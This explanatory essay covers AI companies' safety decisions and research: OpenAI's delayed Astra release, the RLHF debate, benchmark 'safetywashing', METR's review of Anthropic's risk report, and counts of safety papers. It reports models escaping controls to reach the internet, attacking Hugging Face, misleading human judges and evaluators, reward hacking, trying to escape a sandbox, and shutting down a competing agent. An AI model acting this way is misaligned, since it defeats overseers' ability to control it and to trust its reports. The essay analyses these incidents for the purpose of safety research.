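OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned customers that the new protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the first limited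 release on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown.

The new controls soon failed. On 2 September an internal research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Later that month OpenAI again halted training of its most capable models, and it resumed on 1 October, this time without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. A review also found earlier, unnoticed cases of unauthorised access.

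On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Associated Press). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model wasn't good enough at staying within what it was authorised to do or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI never released it, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later.

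After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI had promised to treat faults in behaviour like these as reasons to block a launch, and it kept that promise at least once. It was also under much more pressure to do so than in 2025, since it made the decision after the Hugging Face attack and announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

### Comparing the cases

| | How visible was the harm? | Was there an agreed measure? | Who could stop? |
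|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o's flattery** | Obvious to the public within days | For user approval, but not for sycophancy | Managers, who launched despite the testers' warning |
| **Users in distress** | Mostly hidden in private conversations | Only after OpenAI built one, and clinicians often disagreed | Unclear, since the harm didn't come from a single launch |
| **The long-running model** | Visible to staff who monitored it | Not until staff turned the failures into tests | Someone at OpenAI, whom it hasn't named |
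| **Astra** | Mainly a forecast, but other models had just attacked a company | A written threshold | OpenAI's leaders, under a framework that required safeguards |

Agreeing on a measure beforehand seems to have made a large difference. OpenAI slowed Astra because it could not rule out a danger that its framework had already defined. The Model Behavior team had seen HH's fault firsthand, but it had no test score to weigh against the A/B results, which favoured launching, and no rule that gave its judgement priority.

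However, the decisions also differed in how much stopping would affect customers. OpenAI could pause an internal model without upsetting any customers, while ChatGPT's users noticed every change to GPT-4o. Astra was a commercial product, but the company could delay it before anyone depended on it. Four decisions at one company are too few to separate these explanations.

In April 2025, OpenAI lacked a rule for acting on a warning before the harm became public. The formal power to stop was probably not the main thing missing, since the company withdrew HH within days. It was still unclear who applied the new rules in August 2026, when TNW noted that OpenAI hadn't said who decided to slow Astra.

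These cases are also a selected sample. They all come from OpenAI, which publishes accounts of its own failures and attracts many reporters. Companies have more reason to describe a problem once they have a fix to announce, and reporters are more likely to hear about a warning if someone ignored it and harm followed. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data and explained how it would report such incidents in future (Constantin, 2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Regular reports should make the sample less dependent on scandals, but they won't cover incidents the company fails to detect.

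The public cases may also leave out warnings that turned out to be wrong. If users had been happy with HH, few people outside OpenAI would have learned that its testers had doubts. These cases therefore can't show how often such doubts are justified, or how many good updates a company would delay by always acting on them.

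## Does safety research that improves the product also make it safer?

OpenAI lost time and money by delaying Astra, but safety research that also improves the product doesn't require that sacrifice. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a safety technique that helped turn language models into a mass-market product. People still disagree about whether it also made AI safer.

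### How RLHF works

A programmer can easily write a rule that rewards a model for winning at chess, but nobody can write one that identifies a helpful answer. RLHF instead uses the judgements of people who read two answers to the same request and choose the better one.

Researchers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, *r*. They adjust it until the gap between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

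chance that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if answer 1 leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two.

The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can score millions of answers that no person has read, so a modest number of human comparisons can guide a large amount of training.

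But the reward model only imitates the people who made the comparisons, and it is least reliable on answers unlike any they saw. A language model that searches hard enough for high scores will find bad answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty when the language model moves away from its starting point:

total reward = *r* − *β* × ln(new probability / old probability)

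The probabilities are the model's chances of giving that answer now and before this training. If *β* is 0.1, an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely loses about 0.7 points. A larger *β* makes it harder for the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes, but also limits how much it can improve.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and five colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one closer to what they wanted. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do backflips. OpenAI's announcement also described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to have grasped the object.

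In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he started working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI involved people judging a model's actions, but most researchers he talked to considered this impractical. He wanted to get a basic version working so that people would take an interest in its deeper problems. He also planned to move on to more ambitious methods, such as debate between AI systems.

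The method moved towards products in stages. OpenAI's safety researchers finished their first project with language models in 2019. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained a model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones. When they trained it too hard against the reward model, its scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less. Christiano thought the method now seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and a separate team formed around that work.

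*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked answers from the model. OpenAI used these to train versions of GPT-3, its language model from 2020. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The extra training improved the product with less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

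In tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT also made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Other safety results were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that request, and it produced more than GPT-3 when asked for toxic text. It showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. These results make sense for a model trained to follow instructions, since some instructions are harmful. The researchers had also told the contractors producing training data to put helpfulness to the user first.

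The training lowered the model's scores on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French to English, a loss that researchers call an "alignment tax". Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data reversed much of the loss, but scores in reading comprehension and translation did not fully recover.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, using a newer model and nearly the same method. The main change was that contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

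RLHF as InstructGPT used it is now only one part of post-training, because developers have since added other methods. Anthropic had a model compare answers according to written principles, which reduced the need for human judges. Direct preference optimisation, from 2023, trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. From 2024, companies trained models much more on tasks that a computer can check, such as maths problems and programs that must pass tests. OpenAI also taught models to reason about its written safety rules before answering.

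### The dispute over RLHF

Christiano still defended the work on RLHF in 2023. He argued that researchers can't easily study the hard problems of alignment until someone has solved the basic ones. For example, few people will worry about a model deceiving its human judges if nobody has trained a model with human judges. Building the basic version also taught researchers how to carry out such projects, and proposals such as debate need many of the same components. He added that improving RLHF isn't automatically progress in safety, and that each project needs its own justification.

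Critics make two main objections to RLHF, and each needs different evidence. One is that it made AI more profitable and so left less time to prepare for dangerous systems. The other is that it hides faults without removing them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued for the first objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He guessed that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano replied that the chat format, easy access and a better underlying model mattered more than RLHF. He thought OpenAI could have got a very similar effect by training the model on good example conversations instead.

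Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. Habryka was counting total AI investment, perhaps $200–500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is only 2–5%. Christiano was probably willing to accept that figure. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought artificial general intelligence forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks was closer. If half of that effect was due to RLHF, Habryka's estimate implies at least 4 to 8 weeks from RLHF. These are guesses, but even as a critic, Habryka wasn't claiming that RLHF had sped things up by years.

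A few weeks later, Habryka found what he considered better evidence. Microsoft had released a Bing chatbot that was sometimes hostile to its users, and another commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka cited this guess and argued that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. If the guess was right, the Bing case supports his claim about commercial impact. But it also suggests that RLHF makes chatbots behave better, and that this is part of why they sell.

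The second objection is that the better behaviour may not be real. People can reward only what looks good to them, so a model may learn to look good, like the robot hand in front of the camera. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this by giving people a few minutes to judge models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks. RLHF made the models better at convincing people that their answers were right but no better at answering correctly, and people accepted more incorrect answers. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was a more familiar case of training on approval.

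Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF and look for the hidden faults in them, and that they can also use RLHF to create realistic examples of a model fooling its overseers. He thought developers without RLHF would have found other ways to cover up the symptoms.

An experiment with newer training methods gives this reply some support. The Japanese technology publication ITmedia (2026) reported that Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month in April 2026 while it reviewed them. More than 10% of the tasks were faulty, including some that were broken and some that allowed reward hacking. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, that model tried to escape its sandbox, attack other systems and change its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor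 Anthropic's released models behaved comparably.

The 80 tasks show how a fault in training can harm both the product and safety, though they didn't test human feedback. A coding model that cheats on tests is a nuisance to customers, and learning to cheat may also make it more dangerous. Repairing the tasks should help with both problems. But researchers found out how serious the danger could be only by deliberately making a worse model, which no customer would have asked them to do.

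Neither side of the RLHF dispute has the evidence to prove its case. Christiano would have to show that having RLHF early brought forward safety methods or discoveries, and that these work on faults people can't easily see. He concedes his timing was poor. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. Researchers could perhaps have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other problems in the meantime.

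Critics who say RLHF sped up AI would have to show that nobody else would soon have built something as good, and that the lost weeks would have helped safety more than what researchers learned from RLHF. Those who say it hides faults would have to compare versions of the same model with and without it, find serious faults that RLHF caused or made harder to detect, and show that developers were less careful as a result. Wen and colleagues provide part of that comparison, but only for people working under time pressure on tasks with known answers.

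Christiano thought a better argument against his work was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models at all. Dario Amodei, his manager on the 2017 project, now runs Anthropic on the opposite view. In a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei argued that a company can raise the industry's safety standards much more effectively if its models are among the best.

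Amodei's main evidence was a list of measures that had made Anthropic safer at a commercial cost. He said biologists joke about the company's strict biology filters, and competitors advertise looser ones. He also said Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei was defending his company, but a safeguard that loses customers is at least hard to explain as a product improvement.

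### When a safety score measures ability

When a company announces that its new model scores higher than the last one on a safety benchmark, the improvement may come from the safety team's work or just from the model being larger. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated which benchmarks could be used to distinguish these causes.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as maths, reasoning and medical knowledge. They combined each model's results into one ability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship and −100% means the reverse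 order.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| **QuALITY** | Understanding long passages (used in research on overseeing AI) | 88.8% |
| **ETHICS** | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| **TruthfulQA** | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| **MT-Bench** | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| **GPQA** | Graduate-level science (also used in oversight research) | 77.7% |
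| **Chatbot Arena** | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| **Discrim-Eval** | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| **CrowS-Pairs** | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| **BBQ, ambiguous questions** | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| **MACHIAVELLI** | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| **Sycophancy** | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Most of the benchmarks in the top half of the table were therefore at least as closely tied to ability as a typical ability test. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure roughly what RLHF trains for, so a company can do better on them without making anything safer. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

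The negative results are more worrying because more capable models were more likely to repeat the user's opinion. The correlation was almost the same in models without chat training, so RLHF can't fully explain this flattery. A company could not have relied on general progress to fix the fault.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the research topic. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose one model always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while another always gives 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, is 0.21 for the first model and 0.0475 for the second. Lower is better, so the second model looks better calibrated, although it is only more accurate. In the study, Brier scores had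 a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report how closely its scores correlate with models' general ability. A company could go further and estimate how a model of the same ability would normally score. Suppose scores usually rise by 5 points for each unit of ability. If a new model is 2 units more capable and scores 12 points higher, 10 of those points would be expected from the gain in ability. At most, the other 2 are evidence that the safety work added something beyond that gain.

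A benchmark can still be useful for safety when its scores correlate strongly with capability. If a more capable model gives fewer people wrong medical advice, those people are safer, even if no safety researcher was involved. The correlation is also measured across different models, so it provides little evidence about a method tested on a single model. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be a fair way to compare calibration methods on one model. The correlation is likewise little reason to discount InstructGPT's gains in truthfulness, because Ouyang and colleagues compared it with GPT-3 models of the same size.

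The low correlations also call for caution. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 33% could reflect a true correlation from about zero to 60%. A low correlation can also mean that the benchmark is a bad test. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The argument is less dated than the figures, because a company can check its own benchmarks in the same way.

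In November 2026, Anthropic said that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on "a set of evals someone built", according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refused every question about suicide could do well on a test that counted refusals, but it would not direct a person in crisis to help. Anthropic recommends measuring whether answers make harm more or less likely, and testing for refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones. This would remove some misleading scores, but a developer would still need to compare models of similar ability to know whether its safety work had helped.

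### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

A company can also argue for a model's safety by combining many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, did this for Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. According to *Making Sense of the Misalignment Risk Model* (2026), the 186-page report covered the dangers of misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. ITmedia reported that Mythos 5 had misled evaluators in tests about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent in a shared workspace.

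Anthropic argued that the models probably couldn't do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the harm a misaligned model might attempt. Any one of these could keep the risk low. For example, a badly misaligned model is fairly safe if it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and successful training makes even a very capable model safe.

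It therefore matters which layer an outside reviewer finds convincing. In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

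A model's limited ability is a good reason to think it is safe today, but that reason will weaken with each more capable release and may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much greater access, agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

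The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR judged Anthropic's safety case but did not test whether tying safety research to products works. Anthropic does both product work and long-term research, and METR didn't try to separate their effects. A company that kept all its safety researchers away from its products might have received the same verdict, because its models could have been safe for the same reason.

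## Which safety questions are neglected when products set the agenda?

Published papers are an imperfect record of a company's research, but outsiders can count them. Two groups of researchers did so and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One found that AI companies publish too little about the dangers of more advanced systems, while the other found that they publish too little about the possible harms of products already on sale.

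### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the companies' websites and searched an online archive for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the three companies. They kept technical work on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, but not work on correcting systems already in use. They assigned each of the remaining 80 papers to a single category.

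| Category | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human feedback** | Train models on people's judgements, even of answers people struggle to check | 31 | 39% | Still well studied |
| **Interpretability** | Explain what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% | Still well studied |
| **Robustness** | Keep a model reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 | 13% | Still well studied |
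| **Safety evaluations** | Test for dangerous abilities and behaviour | 9 | 11% | Still well studied |
| **Power-seeking** | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to gather power | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| **Honest AI** | Get models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| **Safety by design** | Build a different, inherently safer sort of AI | 2 | 3% | Lasting neglect |
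| **Unlearning** | Remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| **Model organisms** | Build misaligned models on purpose and study them | 1 | 1% | Lasting neglect |
| **Multi-agent safety** | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% | Lasting neglect |
| **Control** | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues considered how research in each category affects a company's reputation, its ability to satisfy regulators and the usefulness of its models, both to explain this concentration and to allow for work that companies keep private.

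Training a model on human feedback makes it less likely to insult users or produce something illegal, and better at following instructions. But the category includes both methods that companies can use immediately and methods such as debate, which may need years of work. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer the quick ones, so the 39% is a poor guide to how much effort goes into overseeing systems more capable than people.

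Safety evaluations help a company satisfy regulators and reassure customers. The company also has a reason to design the tests itself, because it can then fit them to the way it works or make them easy to pass.

Interpretability fits the analysis less well. Customers hardly notice it, and its benefits to products are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. They had left values out of the analysis, so their explanation is weakest for interpretability, the second-largest category.

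They expected neglect to last where every incentive is weak or discourages the research. One example is research on model organisms, which are AI models deliberately built to misbehave so that researchers can study them. A company that builds a deceptive model may alarm the public and give regulators a reason to act. If one of its products later deceives someone, a court may also be more likely to find the company negligent, because it knew about the danger. And product groups learn little about improving a complicated model from a simple one built to misbehave.

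Companies may have less to gain from research on multi-agent safety because it can be unclear whom to blame for a failure, for example if trading programs from four companies crash a market together. This research may also require rivals to cooperate, which can raise antitrust concerns. Safety by design would mean replacing deep learning, the method behind all the leading models, with systems that would probably be less capable at first.

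### Harm from products in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated from January 2020 to March 2025. They came from the same three companies, Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. A keyword search and a language model picked out 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of AI systems, both before and after launch. The companies' papers were mostly about alignment and testing models, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

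They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words related to high-stakes uses and risks. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they divided the credit by author, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this measure, 67 corporate papers and 217 academic ones dealt with these subjects.

| Subject | Academic papers | Corporate papers | Academic papers per corporate paper |
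|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine** | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| **Misinformation** | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| **Finance** | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| **Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors)** | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| **Behaviour (flattery, persuasion, addiction)** | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| **Advertising, marketing and hiring** | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| **Disclosure and auditing** | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| **Copyright** | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **All generative AI** | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

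The totals are 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones. These are shares of everything the two groups published on generative AI, including work on making models faster or better at maths, not just of safety research. Elsewhere in the study, Strauss and colleagues give smaller counts of generative AI papers, which would make the shares about 5% and 7%.

Either way, the gap between companies and universities is small, and both mostly work on other things. But companies published almost as many papers on accuracy as universities did, despite publishing far fewer papers overall. Customers complain about hallucinations and broken code, so product groups gain most from work on accuracy. Without the accuracy papers, the corporate share falls to about 3% and the academic share to about 5%.

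All these numbers are rough because they come from keyword searches. The medical search used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a paper about patients who ask a chatbot for a diagnosis. The behaviour search included "reward hacking", which is often a fault in training and may never affect a customer. None of the papers under behaviour dealt with addiction or people's relationships with chatbots. Yet OpenAI and MIT had been studying the effects of heavy use on people since autumn 2024, so a company can be working on a subject even when the count for it is zero.

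### How both complaints can be true

Suppose a company publishes 100 papers on generative AI, of which 20 are about safety. Sixteen of those are about training and testing its models, two are about systems that may exist in ten years, and two are about how chatbots affect their users. Delaney and colleagues would leave out the two papers on users and find that only 2 of the remaining 18 concern distant risks. Strauss and colleagues would find that only 2 of the 100 concern harm in use. Both would be right, because most of the company's safety research is about training and testing its models.

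A company has the most to gain from safety research that helps it build and launch its next model. Training on human feedback improves the model, and the company needs evaluations before it can launch. Research on a danger ten years away brings in little money, and research on harm from a current product can cost the company money. For example, a paper showing that the company's chatbot makes lonely people lonelier might help someone sue the company.

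The two groups also classify work on human feedback differently. Delaney and colleagues consider it close to the product because it makes chatbots helpful, while Strauss and colleagues consider it far from the product because researchers do it before launch and seldom examine what happens to users afterwards. Readers who hear only that companies "focus on alignment" could therefore take it as evidence for either complaint.

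Strauss and colleagues blame worry about existential risk as well as commerce. They think this worry, which shaped the field of alignment, has drawn researchers towards the model itself and away from the people who use it. If they are right, moving safety researchers closer to products might fill some of this gap, although it would do nothing for distant risks. But a company with no interest in existential risk would still have reasons not to publish evidence of harm from its own products.

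Unpublished work affects the two counts differently. Delaney and colleagues think companies are especially likely to hold back work on robustness because it could help attackers, so the 13% figure for robustness is probably too low. Work on distant risks may be missing too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect" and that the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

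Companies probably leave more of their research on harm in use unpublished. A company can see its product's failures in its logs every day and must study them to fix them, but it rarely needs to write a paper about them. Strauss and colleagues also left out companies' system cards. Their 4% is therefore better evidence about what outsiders can learn than about what companies know, and publication review can widen the gap between the two.

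The results also depend on what counts as a paper. Zach Stein-Perlman posted the 2024 study on a forum. In the comments on that post, *IAPS* (2024), the DeepMind interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the search had missed about half of the company's interpretability output. He listed three papers that clearly belonged. Adding them would raise interpretability from 24% to 27% of the total, which matters for comparing companies but barely changes the overall picture. Delaney replied that the titles lacked the search terms and that DeepMind's website didn't link to the papers. The count included informal research updates from Anthropic, because Anthropic called them papers on its website, but not similar posts from DeepMind.

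Conmy also thought the human feedback category included almost any post-training paper that mentioned aligning something. A narrower definition could change the counts more than the omissions he pointed out would. The small categories are even more sensitive to how papers are classified. Delaney and colleagues' power-seeking category includes an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, and they note that it overlaps with model organisms. Moving that one paper would double the number of papers on model organisms.

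Stein-Perlman called counting papers crude because it ignores how good they are. That is a serious limitation when a category has only one paper. A single convincing demonstration that safety training fails to remove deception may be worth more than ten small improvements to human feedback.

### What happened to the forecast

Testing the 2024 forecast properly would require repeating the count with the same search terms. Individual projects from 2025 and 2026 can show whether anyone has started work in a category that was nearly empty, but not how the percentages have changed.

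The forecast of neglect looks weakest for model organisms. Anthropic, for example, deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks. In another exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues to find it. Delaney and colleagues had partly allowed for this by saying that Anthropic, which pioneered such work, might continue it against its incentives.

The incentives may also have changed. Delaney and colleagues assumed that a deliberately misaligned model would teach a company little about its products. But such research became useful for products once a fault like the one the 80 tasks encouraged began to affect customers. Companies would still lack this incentive to study a danger that hasn't appeared in any current model, and one company's projects don't show that its competitors have changed their minds.

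The forecast was more accurate on multi-agent safety. The zero understates the work in this category, because DeepMind had published tests of how AI systems cooperate under a title, "Melting Pot", that contained none of the search terms. Google continued that interest with a later study of AGI as a network of agents. But companies started running large groups of agents before they had good ways to oversee them. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report.

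Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, said afterwards that the field lacked "good approaches" for understanding what a group of agents is doing and why. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which often missed important details or were overconfident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported his remarks. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but that is little reason to doubt Greenblatt, because he was describing the weakness of his own team's methods.

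The attack also removes one reason Delaney and colleagues gave for expecting companies to neglect the subject, which was that nobody would know whom to blame. That reason makes sense for agents from several developers, but every agent in this attack belonged to OpenAI. A company now has good reason to study how its own agents behave together. It has much less reason to study how they behave with a competitor's, so the part of the problem that requires companies to cooperate may stay neglected.

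Research on control and honesty has grown, as Delaney and colleagues expected. In early 2025, Rohin Shah said that the biggest change in his DeepMind team's plans was a lot more work on monitoring, especially of the reasoning that models write down before they answer. By July 2026, the team expected control to be one of the main areas where it would put its research into practice. OpenAI has published tests of how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning. In a joint 2025 paper, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also asked developers to preserve people's ability to monitor this reasoning.

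A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post asked why control wasn't on the list of subjects likely to stay neglected, given that it had no papers and few commercial benefits. Delaney and colleagues reasoned that companies would take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. Greenblatt and others did the early work outside the large companies, and the companies then adopted the idea. Control lets a company use a model it can't fully trust. That doesn't make a chatbot better, but it becomes more valuable as models do more work unsupervised.

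Safety by design shows less sign of change. Unlearning is harder to judge because companies can pursue the same aim by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Delaney and colleagues expected filtering to work less well than unlearning, since a model might infer the missing material, but filtering fits more easily into how companies already train models.

Companies have also published more about harm from the use of their products since March 2025, when Strauss and colleagues stopped counting. For example, OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of mental distress, which is the kind of information the study found missing. But OpenAI published the estimates in a post about improving ChatGPT's responses, and the post's title contains none of the study's keywords for behaviour, so someone repeating the search could easily miss them.

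### Researchers outside the companies

Company researchers help get some neglected work done by mentoring people outside the company, either in their spare time or as part of their jobs. Early in 2025, around ten members of Shah's team did substantial outside mentoring. Over the previous year, they had supervised about 50 researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Mentoring let the team support important work that met neither of Shah's criteria.

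Twenty-five papers is a lot compared with the 2024 count, whose 80 papers work out at about 31 a year from all three companies together. The comparison isn't exact, because the two counts follow different rules. But the 2024 search required the first author to work at a company, so it would probably have missed most of the mentored papers. A company's influence on safety research can therefore extend well beyond its own publications.

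Mentoring outside researchers takes few resources and lets a company explore ideas that no product needs. Mentors usually know more than the people they supervise, though, so their views about what matters are likely to shape the projects. Outside researchers also normally can't use the company's unreleased models, so mentoring suits questions they can study on small or public models.

Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research suits academics because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to papers. Model organisms, which are simple by design, should suit them too. Universities already do most of the published research on bias, medicine and misinformation, but few can afford to train a model like the ones people use.

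Governments can fund research that has no obvious customer. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, one of the main approaches to safety by design. A company's neglect of this work matters less when a public body spends that much on it. But the problem is still hard, even with funding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long advocated a more theoretical approach to safe design, moved away from that approach because it doubted that results would arrive in time.

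Research on the harm products cause in use needs data more than computing power. A psychologist can't tell whether a chatbot encourages dependence without seeing how people use it over several months, and only the company has those records. Strauss and colleagues describe researchers working from press reports of incidents and from small collections of conversations that happened to become public. Even Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing private details covered only users of its app, not the customers of businesses that build services on its models.

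Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders different levels of access. Verified academics would see limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would get some protection from lawsuits over what they disclosed. Strauss and colleagues compare this to banking, where the law requires banks to report suspicious transactions and shields them from liability when they do so in good faith.

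This looks technically feasible, since companies already record the data to run their services. Privacy is the harder problem, because conversations with a chatbot often reveal more than bank transfers do. Someone who discusses suicide or an affair may be identifiable even after the company removes her name. Researchers could perhaps send their questions to the company and get back only totals, but they would depend on the company to run the analysis honestly.

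### Access for outside evaluators

Companies have recently given outsiders more access, but mainly to people who study the models. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR's staff the employee-like access it had promised. It wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six people from METR have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

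METR can't see customer data or the details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

The first projects at OpenAI cover similar ground. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's staff will spend six weeks at the company checking how well its tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

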